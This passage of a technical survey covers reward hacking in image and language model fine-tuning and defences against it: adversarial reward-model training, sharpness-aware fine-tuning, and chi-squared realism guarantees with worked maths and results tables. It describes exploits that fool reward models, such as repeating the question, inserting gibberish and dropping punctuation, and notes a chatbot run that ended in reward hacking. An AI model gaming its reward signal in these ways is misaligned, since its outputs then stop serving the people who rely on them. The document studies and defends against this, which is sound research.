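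Adv-GRPO achieved 96% of Flow-GRPO's gain in PickScore, which suggests that much of the preference signal survived retraining. Such a large gain would be unlikely if the retrained scorer were rewarding very different images. This also fits with the remaining loss of quality, since a scorer that keeps most of its preferences probably keeps many of its errors too.

The DINO version has no preference signal to lose, because people's taste affects it only through the choice of references and whatever human judgements went into making Qwen-Image. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed GAN-RM, a reward model that replaces preference labels with discriminator-style training. Training without preference labels may be acceptable when the aim is images that most people find well made, but it would defeat the purpose of a scorer fitted to one shopper, because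 a discriminator trained on shared references would push every shopper's designs towards the same look.

### Flattening the scorer

The remedy for sharp directions that Kim and Sim proposed, introduced earlier, needs neither new labels nor a retrained scorer. They call it Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT). Each training step works as follows:

1. Generate an image and compute the gradient of its score.
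2. Find the small change to the image that lowers the score most, and the small change to the generator's weights that does the same.
3. Generate the image again with the altered weights, add the change to the image, and compute how to raise the score from there.
4. Apply that update to the original weights.

For a small change of size $\rho$ to the image, the score after the worst change is approximately

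$$r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert.$$

This objective subtracts a penalty from the score, as the objectives with a realism term do, but it penalises steepness. The penalty is larger for an image on a narrow peak of the score than for one on a broad plateau.

The formula also shows that RSA-FT can't fix errors where the score rises at the same rate everywhere. In the earlier colour saturation example, the scorer is a straight line, so the penalty is the same for every image and the search still pushes saturation too far. Broad biases towards vivid colour or photorealism could survive for the same reason.

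RSA-FT improved HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward scores in all 16 combinations of generator, training method and prompt set in the main results. The table shows results on the HPD prompts for ReFL, one of the gradient methods. HPSv2 was the training reward.

| Training | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, untuned | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| SDXL, ReFL | 31.21 | 22.66 | 1.039 |
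| SDXL, ReFL with RSA-FT | 32.66 | 23.08 | 1.111 |
| SD3, untuned | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| SD3, ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 | 1.151 |
| SD3, ReFL with RSA-FT | 31.43 | 22.41 | 1.168 |

With SDXL, ordinary ReFL already improved both held-out scores, so there was no obvious exploitation for RSA-FT to prevent. RSA-FT also raised HPSv2 itself, whereas a method that only blocked exploitation would probably lower it. Part of RSA-FT's benefit is probably that training on a smoother score works better. With SD3, ReFL lowered PickScore slightly, and RSA-FT brought it back to about where it started.

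Seventeen raters preferred the appearance of the RSA-FT version in 57% to 65% of comparisons and its match to the prompt in 57% to 68%, depending on the generator and method. Kim and Sim consider this study too small to be conclusive. RSA-FT relies on the scorer's gradient, and they leave extending it to policy-gradient training for future work.

### Training a reward model on attacks

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) retrain a language reward model on outputs chosen to expose its errors. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to find answers that the first one overrates. In the controlled experiments, the two models differed only in the random order of their training data.

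An attacker, itself a language model, learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that maximise

$$R_1(x)-\lambda R_2(x),$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack, $R_2$ the score from the second model, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. The answer must also score above the average for ordinary answers on $R_1$, or the attacker's reward drops sharply. Without that condition, the attacker could do well by writing answers that both models score poorly, and in a test without it the attack never succeeded.

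Adv-RM keeps only the attacks on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each attack with an ordinary answer and marks the ordinary answer as preferred. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find successful attacks.

The attacks exposed serious errors in well-regarded reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the overrated answer was worse in 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs, depending on the reward model.

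Language models that Bukharin and colleagues trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary reward model. Adv-RM therefore makes it less important to stop training at the right moment, but it improved the best result during training only slightly. It also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

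Adv-RM has two safeguards that Adv-GRPO lacks. It keeps the original human comparisons in the training data, so retraining can't simply erase the preference signal. It also marks an answer as bad only when there is evidence for that, whereas Adv-GRPO's discriminator loss treats every generated image as a bad example. The balance of the training data still matters, since adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar.

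Disagreement between two reward models is evidence that an answer is bad, but only for unusual answers. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 on the attacks and only −0.05 on ordinary answers. If both models overrate the same answer, the attacker isn't rewarded for producing it. An image version that paired PickScore with HPSv2 could have this problem, since both are built on CLIP. ImageReward or HPSv3 would be a better partner for PickScore.

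### A scorer for stronger generators

*HPSv3++* updates HPSv3 before generator training begins, using images from newer generators and from generators partway through reinforcement learning. First, Qwen-Image made six images for each of about 185,000 prompts, and human annotators picked the best and worst, separately for aesthetics and for match to the prompt. Filtering left about 212,000 pairs. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, as do the images GRPO compares.

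The first stage of training adds these choices while protecting what HPSv3 had learned. At each step, the method computes one gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ from the new data and another $g_{\text{ref}}$ from the old. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g = g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}.$$

If $g_{\text{new}}=(1,-1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}}=(0,1)$, the update becomes $(1,0)$. The protection is incomplete, since the finished scorer was about one point less accurate than HPSv3 on the ImageReward test set and about two points less accurate on Pick-a-Pic. A similar step might protect PickScore's preferences in Adv-GRPO.

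The second stage adds unlabelled images from generators of different ability and from several points in reinforcement learning. The scorer also receives a number indicating how far training has progressed. One part of the loss makes it spread its scores more widely across images for the same prompt. In the paper's example, the spread of HPSv3's scores shrank from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning, while the new scorer's grew from 1.23 to 2.67. But GRPO normally divides by the spread of scores within each group, so a wider spread helps only if the scores also rank the images better. Because the images are unlabelled, the scorer gets no direct information about which ones came from exploitation.

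Accuracy on the HPDv3 test set rose from 76.9% for HPSv3 to 86.7%, and nearly all of the gain came from the second stage. Some of that gain could come from the scorer recognising which generator made an image, because the second stage trains it to judge a generator's ability. Recognition can't explain all of the improvement, since accuracy also rose on the new test pairs, in which both images come from Qwen-Image.

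Twelve annotators then compared images from two versions of Qwen-Image, one trained on each scorer. They preferred the version trained on the new scorer 77.5% of the time across 100 prompts, which is the most direct evidence that the update helps.

The automatic measures gave mixed results. After 500 steps of training FLUX.1-dev, the GenEval score had risen from 0.870 to 0.903 with the new scorer and fallen to 0.825 with HPSv3. On SDXL it fell from 0.869 to 0.831 with the new scorer and to 0.803 with HPSv3. CLIPScore, which measures match to the prompt, ended lower with the new scorer than with HPSv3 on both FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. CLIPScore tends to be lower for detailed images, so this could be an error in the measure, but the images could also have been drifting from their prompts.

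*HPSv3++* reports that aggressive training settings made both scorers more prone to exploitation. With cautious settings, the images produced by training against each scorer looked much more alike. The new scorer's weights stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so enough optimisation can still find errors that the scorer's training data didn't cover.

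## When closeness to real data keeps the score reliable

A scorer with known errors can still be safe to optimise if the generator stays close to data on which the scorer is mostly right. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true preference, based on the gain in score, the distance from the reference data, and how well the scorer agrees with people on those data.

### Deriving the guarantee

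Let $p$ be the distribution of the reference data and $q$ the distribution of the optimised generator's outputs. Let $\tilde z$ be the score minus its mean under $p$, divided by its standard deviation under $p$, and let $z$ be true preference standardised in the same way. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference data. Their correlation there is $r$, which must be positive. The averages $\mathbb{E}_q[\tilde z]$ and $\mathbb{E}_q[z]$ are the generator's gains over the reference data in score and in true preference.

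The difference $u = \tilde z - rz$ has mean 0 on the reference data and variance $1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1-r^2$. Exploitation raises the score by raising $u$, and the proof limits how far $u$ can rise:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[u] = \sum_x (q-p)\,u = \sum_x \big(\sqrt{p}\,u\big)\,\frac{q-p}{\sqrt{p}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_x p\,u^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x \frac{(q-p)^2}{p}} = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: if you multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products, the total can't exceed the product of the lists' lengths. One length here is the standard deviation of $u$. The square of the other is the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. Since $\mathbb{E}_q[u] = \mathbb{E}_q[\tilde z] - r\,\mathbb{E}_q[z]$, rearranging gives

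$$\mathbb{E}_q[z] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_q[\tilde z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If $r = 0.6$, then $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.8$. If score and true preference were both normally distributed, a scorer with this correlation would rank about 70% of random pairs correctly, which is similar to common image scorers. A score gain of 1 with $\chi^2 = 1$ guarantees a true gain of at least $(1-0.8)/0.6 \approx 0.33$ standard deviations. A larger score gain of 1.5 with $\chi^2 = 4$ does not guarantee any true gain, because $1.5 - 0.8\times 2$ is negative.

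The guarantee is conservative. In the earlier example of picking the best of $n$ images, quality and error had equal variance, so $r$ is about 0.71. Best-of-$n$ has $\chi^2 = (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, so the guarantee holds only up to $n = 12$, yet the expected quality of the best of 100 was still well above average. The limit is this low because the theorem also has to cover scorers with the same correlation whose errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring images.

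Laidlaw and colleagues take $p$ from the original policy's behaviour, but the proof works for any reference distribution. If $p$ consists of photographs, gains are measured relative to those photographs, so a positive guarantee would mean that people like the outputs better than the photographs. That is much harder to achieve than an improvement on the original generator.

### Estimating the distance with a discriminator

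The divergence also equals the average of $q/p - 1$ over the generator's outputs. An ideal discriminator gives the ratio, since $q/p = (1-D)/D$. An output with $D = 0.5$ contributes 0 to the average, one with $D = 0.1$ contributes 8, and one with $D = 0.01$ contributes 98. If one output in 100 has $D = 0.01$ and the rest have $D$ near 0.5, that one output raises $\chi^2$ to almost 1.

A KL penalty uses the logarithm of the same ratio and penalises rare outputs much less heavily. In Kwa and colleagues' example of rare but very large errors, the change with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats has a $\chi^2$ of about 1,000.

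Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm ORPO. It alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy, with the reward

$$R'(x) = S(x) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_S\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the score on the reference data. A better scorer therefore needs a weaker penalty. In practice, they limit the size of the penalty on any one output, because training crashed without a limit. They also drop the top and bottom 1% of ratios when they estimate $\chi^2$. In the example above, this would remove the one output in 100 that mattered. The reward would still penalise that output, but the estimate of $\chi^2$ would be close to 0 and couldn't support the guarantee.

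The guarantee doesn't hold for the fashion system's penalty, $(D-1)^2$, either. Suppose a generator makes only one kind of image, which accounts for 1% of the reference data. An ideal discriminator gives it $D \approx 0.01$, so the penalty is 0.98, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 10. If the kind is one in a million, the penalty is 1.00 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 1,000. The scorer's errors can add more to the score as $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows, but the penalty can't exceed 1, so it can't always outweigh them.

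The fashion discriminator was also frozen before the search began, so its output doesn't estimate the ratio for optimised designs. The theorem applies to the average over a distribution of outputs, but the fashion search returns only a few selected images. The penalty can still improve those images, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Tests on five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested four tasks besides the traffic one described earlier. In the first, a policy sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the rules' political downsides. In the second, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin before health. In the third, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. In the fourth, a chatbot trains on a reward model with 70 million parameters,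 and a reward model with 8 billion parameters provides the true reward.

They compared KL with $\chi^2$, applying each as an action penalty and as an occupancy penalty. An action penalty compares what the new and original policies do in each situation. An occupancy penalty compares how often the two policies end up in each situation and what they do there. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength tested. Higher is better.

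| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action $\chi^2$ | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
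| Occupancy $\chi^2$ | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than the original. The choice between action and occupancy penalties mattered most in the glucose task, where the action penalties gave no improvement. A policy can stay close to the original's actions by giving slightly less insulin each time, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

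Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that an action penalty can't give a general guarantee, whatever divergence it uses. In their counterexample, the original policy occasionally leaves a good situation for a permanently bad one, which the proxy wrongly prefers. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of leaving at each step, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before. Raising the chance of leaving to 2% changes the action distribution by only 0.004 nats, but it cuts the discounted time spent in the good situation by a third.

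For a single chatbot reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the table gives only one. Image generators are also less exposed to this problem. The KL summed over the denoising steps is an upper bound, so small changes at each step can't add up without being counted. Averaging over the steps would loosen that bound.

The case for $\chi^2$ over KL is weaker. With occupancy penalties, $\chi^2$ did better in all four tasks in the table, but the difference was large only in the tomato task. In a variant that compared only situations, not actions, KL did better in the traffic and pandemic tasks. For the chatbot, the main advantage of $\chi^2$ was consistency. According to GPT-4o-mini, the five models trained with $\chi^2$ beat the original in 52% to 54% of comparisons. With KL the range was 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking.

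These are also best-case results, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each strength. When the true reward is people's taste, it can't be measured for every run.

### Planning for the worst possible true preference

ORPO maximises a lower bound that isn't the tightest possible. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) considered every true reward with correlation $r$ to the proxy and trained the policy to do well under the worst of them. They solved for the worst case with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation gives the same answer.

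Write true preference as $z = r\tilde z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,w$, where $w$ is uncorrelated with the score on the reference data and has mean 0 and variance 1. Let $g$ be the gain in score. Of the total divergence $\chi^2$, the score gain uses up at least $g^2$, so the average of $w$ can't fall by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. The true gain is therefore at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

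With $r = 0.6$, a score gain of 1 at $\chi^2 = 1$ now guarantees an improvement of 0.60 rather than 0.33. The other example, with $g = 1.5$ and $\chi^2 = 4$, still guarantees nothing. Both limits become positive when $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The new formula therefore guarantees a larger improvement but doesn't extend the range in which reward hacking is ruled out.

Liu and colleagues reran the five tasks. In the table below, "worst case" is the lowest true reward consistent with the correlation, measured in standard deviations from the original policy's average.

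| Task | True: original | True: ORPO | True: new method | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

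The new method trains for the worst case, and its worst case is much better than ORPO's in most tasks. ORPO earned more true reward in three tasks and the new method in two. But the new method beat the original policy in every task, while ORPO's pandemic policy did worse than the original and so met the formal condition for reward hacking.

All the worst-case figures are negative, so neither method guaranteed an improvement, although true reward rose in nine of the ten cases. Leaving the original policy unchanged would have given a worst case of 0, so the new method didn't fully maximise its own objective, perhaps because it underestimated the divergence during training. The figures also leave out situations that the original policy never encountered, where the worst case has no limit.

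A narrower set of possible true rewards gave better guarantees. In one version, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the features in the proxy, such as speed and the distance between cars. The worst case rose to +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. But when they based the worst case on the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacks, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. To get a similar guarantee for images, we would have to know everything that people's taste depends on, and then we would hardly need a learned scorer.

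Both methods need a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues chose values from 0.3 to 0.9 by trial. In the traffic and tomato tasks, moderate values of 0.3 to 0.4 gave the most robust policies.

### Three ways to lose the guarantee

None of these tests involved an image generator, but the theorem indicates what a realism term would need to work with one. The scorer has to be accurate on the reference data, the discriminator has to detect the exploit, and the reference data have to resemble the scorer's training data.

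Suppose the photographs in the reference data are either sharp or blurred and either colour or black-and-white, with all four combinations equally common. For a user who has asked for black-and-white, sharpness is worth two points and black-and-white is worth one. The scorer also gives two points for sharpness, but it gives one point for colour instead of black-and-white. The correlation between the user's points and the scorer's is 0.6. Always picking the highest-scoring kind, sharp colour, gives the user 2 points, compared with an average of 1.5 across the four kinds.

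Suppose someone now removes the blurred photographs to improve the reference data. Among the sharp ones, the scorer is always wrong and the correlation is −1. Optimisation moves the generator from an even mixture, worth 2.5 points, to colour only, worth 2. Every output is a perfectly realistic photograph, so the realism term can penalise only the changed proportions. A scorer can therefore be accurate on varied data because it detects obvious flaws, yet fail on good data, where the images differ only in matters of taste. This may partly explain why training on HPS improved the realism of a weak generator and damaged that of a stronger one.

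Laidlaw and colleagues show that a small enough error on the reference data ensures a high correlation. If the scorer's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the variance in true preference, the correlation $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. Cleaning the data reduces that variance, so the same error may no longer be small enough to ensure a high correlation.

The discriminator fails if it doesn't receive the information that the optimiser is changing. For example, the discriminator might receive a shrunken copy of each image while the scorer uses the full-size one. Suppose the optimiser adds a fine pattern that raises the score by 3.1 standard deviations but disappears when the image shrinks. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for everything, and the estimate of $\chi^2$ is 0. With $r = 0.6$, the formula would certify a true gain of about 5.2 standard deviations for images that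 look the same as before. Errors of this kind are always in the unsafe direction, because an ideal discriminator with only part of the information can underestimate the divergence but never overestimate it.

Too little training has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's discriminator got only a few updates per round, and its policy still entered situations that the original policy never encountered. With longer discriminator training, time spent in these situations fell by about half in the traffic task and by nearly 90% in the tomato task. True reward also fell in both tasks, because a stricter discriminator blocks useful changes too. Adding examples helps slowly, since the theoretical error of the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, and halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

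If the reference data differ from the scorer's training data, the correlation between score and liking can reverse. In the earlier saturation example, the straight-line scorer has a correlation of 0.99 with people's liking on its training images, whose saturation runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference data are vivid landscape photographs with saturation between 1.5 and 2.5. People like these less as saturation rises, but the score keeps rising, so the correlation is −0.97. A generator that stays within the reference photographs would still move towards the ones people like least.

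The remedy is to measure $r$ on the reference data by asking people to compare a sample of them. Accuracy on the scorer's own test set cannot replace this measurement. HPSv3 should be safer than older scorers when the reference data are photographs, because its training comparisons include photographs. Using the scorer's training images as the reference data would remove the mismatch altogether, but many of those images came from old generators, and the realism term would then make new images look more like the old generators' output.

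### What counts as realistic

In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from the distribution of interest. A scanned handwritten digit is realistic among other scanned digits but not among holiday photos. Under this definition, a dull picture of a car park is as realistic as a masterpiece.

An image's probability is a poor measure of its realism, because the most probable outcome can look nothing like a typical one. If a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 300 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 510 heads, yet anyone who got it would suspect a fault. Similarly, image models tend to give high probability to a flat, empty image, so a realism term that rewards probability can push a generator towards bland images.

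Requiring a typical probability instead of a high one doesn't solve this. With a fair coin, every sequence has the same probability, so 1,000 heads is as typical as any other result. For Gaussian noise, probability depends only on the length of the vector. A search could turn the noise into a regular pattern without changing its length, and this test would accept it.

Theis argues that these measures answer the wrong question. They give the probability of an image if it came from the right source, when we want to know whether it did. That requires a comparison with other explanations, as in the density ratio that a discriminator learns. Theis's ideal measure, called a universal critic, is

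$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability under the desired source and $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. For 1,000 fair tosses, the first term is always 1,000 bits. A program that prints 1,000 heads might take 50 bits, so $U$ is 950 and the sequence is clearly suspicious. A patternless sequence has no description much shorter than itself, and $U$ is close to 0.

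No program can compute $K$ exactly, so the universal critic serves as a standard for judging practical methods. Theis cites earlier work in which replacing $K$ with the size of a compressed image file greatly improved the detection of images from the wrong dataset. It isn't clear that such a measure would stay reliable if outputs were optimised against it. Detecting a known set of faults is easier than anticipating every fault an optimiser might find, and Theis notes that weaknesses often appear only once optimisation starts.

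Like a frozen discriminator, a fixed measure that takes one image at a time can't detect a loss of variety, so Theis extends the critic to batches. Suppose a generator has a recurring flaw that takes 1,000 bits to describe and shifts each image by an average of 20 bits from what the real source would produce. One image isn't enough to establish the flaw, but 100 images provide 2,000 bits of evidence, twice the length of the description. The unrequested people in generated scenes are a flaw of this kind.

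*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) applies a related standard to data compression: the output must satisfy every critic a computer could run. For example, the longest run of heads in 1,000 fair coin tosses should be close to 10. A sequence with 500 heads but no run longer than four would fail, as would many sequences that people invent. Output that meets this standard should also satisfy any weaker critic, including a person. But output can satisfy a person and still fail the standard, so a strict realism term can penalise differences that nobody would notice.

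### The cost to good but unfamiliar outputs

Under the guarantee, an excellent new style is penalised as heavily as a scorer error that is equally rare in the reference data. Suppose one style makes up one in 10,000 reference images, and both the score and true preference put it three standard deviations above average. If the generator switches a fraction $f$ of its output to this style, the score gain is $3f$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about $100f$. With $r = 0.6$, the penalty is $80f$, which exceeds the gain for every $f > 0$, so the generator won't adopt the style at all.

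In this example, the style would have to make up about 7% of the reference data before the penalty allowed any move towards it. If it made up 0.01%, the scorer would need a correlation above 0.999. If the reference data don't contain the style at all, $\chi^2$ is infinite and only a perfect scorer would be good enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this caution can also block improvements within the reference data. For every correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, there is a task in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but the guarantee never rises above zero, and another task in which maximising the guarantee leads to the best possible policy. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how much improvement a realism term will block.

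In their experiments, the amount of improvement lost by staying close to the original policy varied widely. The best penalised policy achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 21% in the pandemic task. The original pandemic policy imitated a mixture of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones, and much better strategies may have been too different from these for the penalty to allow.

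This drawback is especially awkward for the fashion system, whose purpose was to design clothes that no shop yet sells. Adding new designs to the reference data after people have judged them can reduce it. The scorer can be trained on the same judgements, so that it becomes more accurate on the kinds of designs the realism term now allows. People need to judge only the unfamiliar designs that score highly.

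## Setting the strength of the realism term

Suppose an output at distance $d$ from the reference data gets a score of $d$, but its true value is $d - d^2/4$. A realism term subtracts $\eta d^2$ from the score, so the optimiser maximises $d - \eta d^2$ and stops at $d = 1/(2\eta)$.

| Strength $\eta$ | Distance and score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | −15 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
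| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The best strength is 0.25, because the penalty then exactly cancels the scorer's error. Doubling the strength still keeps three quarters of the possible gain, while halving it loses all of it. If errors grow like this, setting the strength too high is safer than setting it too low.

The optimiser can't find 0.25 by itself, because the score and the penalty would be the same even if the true value were different. The best strength would be 0.1 if the true value were $d - d^2/10$, and 1 if it were $d - d^2$. A held-out scorer helps only partly. If it makes half of the first scorer's error, it gives $d - d^2/8$. The strength that maximises this held-out score is 0.125, at which the true gain is zero.

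The fashion researchers chose the strength of the realism term by eye from a plot. The chi-squared method computes its coefficient from the correlation between score and true preference, which must be measured first.

### Setting a limit instead

Another approach is to limit the distance and let an algorithm find the strength. In the example, the limit could be $d^2 \le 4$. At $\eta = 0.05$ the optimiser reaches $d^2 = 100$, so the algorithm raises $\eta$. If $d^2$ falls below 4, the algorithm lowers $\eta$, which settles at 0.25. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, use a rule of this kind while training a scorer, but they limit how much the scorer's average prediction can change when its weights change slightly.

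A limit still works if someone doubles every score, whereas a fixed strength of 0.25 would then let the optimiser go twice as far. But somebody still has to choose the limit, and we can tell that 4 is right here only because we know the true value.

Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, derive the limit from the reference data. They design things such as molecules, DNA sequences and robots. They train a neural network to score designs, using earlier designs with known values, then search for designs that maximise its score without testing any during the search. Afterwards, they calculate "true" scores for the chosen designs with a formula, a simulator or another model. These scores don't measure anyone's taste, and in three of the eight tasks they come from models trained on larger datasets, so they can be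 wrong too. But they let researchers compare strengths of the realism term by their actual results, which image researchers can rarely do.

The realism term comes from a critic $c$, which gives each design a number. Training widens the gap between the critic's average outputs on reference and generated designs, while a cap on the network's weights limits how steeply the output can change. Ideally, the gap is then proportional to the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the generated designs would have to move to match the reference set. If every reference design sits at 0 on a line, a group of generated designs at 3 has a distance of 3, and a group at 30 has a distance of 30. The critic can therefore show which group is closer, which an ordinary discriminator can't do when the sets don't overlap.

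The search looks for

$$\max_z f(z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\text{data}}[c(z')] - c(z) \le 0,$$

where $f$ is the score and $z$ is the design, or a list of numbers that a decoder turns into one. A design has to do at least as well on the critic as the average reference design. This is a strict limit, since around half of the real designs may fail it.

### How the algorithm picks the strength

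To apply the limit, Yao and colleagues turn it into a penalty with strength $\lambda$:

$$L(z;\lambda) = -f(z) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(z')] - c(z)\big).$$

Let $g(\lambda)$ be the smallest value of $L$ over all designs. For a design within the limit, the bracket in $L$ is zero or negative, so $g(\lambda)$ is a lower bound on the smallest $-f(z)$ among those designs. The bound is tightest at the $\lambda$ that maximises $g$. In the worked example with the limit $d^2 \le 4$, $g(\eta) = -1/(4\eta) - 4\eta$, which is highest at $\eta = 0.25$.

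For a neural network, nobody can compute $g$ exactly. The algorithm approximates it in four steps:

1. Draw random designs from a normal distribution.
2. Write $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and try 200 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
3. For each $\alpha$, find the design at which the gradients of the score and the penalty come closest to cancelling, and treat it as the minimum of $L$. Discard $\alpha$ if they don't cancel closely enough.
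4. Keep the $\alpha$ with the highest $(1-\alpha)\,g(\lambda)$.

The factor $1-\alpha$ in the last step is a mistake, because it changes which $\alpha$ the algorithm selects. It does little harm in the worked example, where the algorithm would select a strength of 0.32 instead of 0.25 and the true value would be 0.95 instead of 1. But if someone added 100 to every score, the same step would push $\alpha$ to the top of its range, and the score would barely affect the search. Preference scores have no natural zero, so anyone who uses this algorithm with a preference score should leave out the factor.

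Yao and colleagues combined the method with Bayesian optimisation (GABO) and with gradient ascent (GAGA). Each version scores 2,048 designs, recalculates $\alpha$ in every round and retrains the critic every four rounds. The true scorer then evaluates the designs with the best penalised scores.

### Comparing strengths by true score

With one design tested per task, GABO had the best average rank of the 16 methods over the eight tasks, at 3.8. The next best had 5.5, and Bayesian optimisation without the critic had 8.8. GABO came first on only one task, so its lead came from rarely doing badly. GAGA also ranked better than plain gradient ascent, at 7.4 against 9.0.

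They then reran GABO with fixed strengths. The table shows the true score of one tested design on five of the tasks, averaged over ten runs. It also shows each version's average rank among the six over all eight tasks. Branin is a standard mathematical test function.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Branin | Molecules | DNA binding | Protein fluorescence | Gene expression | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
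| 0 | −11.0 | −52.5 | 0.586 | 1.43 | 5.65 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | −9.8 | −4.4 | 0.535 | 1.43 | 4.69 | 3.9 |
| 1 | −7.9 | −83.9 | 0.601 | 1.43 | 5.69 | 3.6 |
| 4 | −5.2 | −43.3 | 0.654 | 1.66 | 6.49 | 2.4 |
| Critic only | −99.5 | −46.8 | 0.454 | 3.74 | 5.26 | 4.8 |
| Adaptive | −2.6 | 21.3 | 0.570 | 3.60 | 7.51 | 1.9 |

No fixed strength was best on every task. For protein fluorescence, ignoring the score worked far better than any fixed strength that used it, but ignoring it on Branin gave very poor results.

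Even so, $\lambda = 4$ was the best or joint best fixed strength on six of the eight tasks, and its average rank was close to the adaptive method's. With gradient ascent, the adaptive method's lead over the best fixed strength was negligible, at 2.3 against 2.4. Yao and colleagues tried nothing between 4 and the critic alone, so a stronger fixed penalty might have done better. The main advantage of the adaptive method is that it did well without anyone checking true scores first.

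### A reliable region measured on molecules

The molecule task rewards molecules that dissolve much better in oil than in water, with extra credit for easy synthesis and few rings. Where the scorer is reliable was measured unusually directly in this task. Its typical error (root mean square) was 4.6 over the whole dataset, 16.5 for molecules with at least one ring and 25.5 for those with at least two.

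Only 6.7% of the molecules have a ring, and 2.7% have two or more. These figures imply that the 2.7% account for about 83% of the scorer's total squared error, while the typical error for molecules without rings is about 1.8. The molecules the scorer predicts poorly are in the dataset but rare, so a realism term can help here only if it penalises rare kinds of design as well as those missing from the data.

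When Yao and colleagues searched without the critic, the highest-scoring molecule had two rings and a disappointing true score. GABO, which uses the critic, produced a long chain without rings. Its true score was 22.1, twice the best in the dataset, so the constraint still allowed designs much better than the reference data.

The average results for this task were mixed. The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten runs.

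| Search | One molecule tested | Best of 128 tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | −52.5 ± 88.8 | 135.3 ± 16.0 |
| With the critic (GABO) | 21.3 ± 33.2 | 122.1 ± 20.6 |
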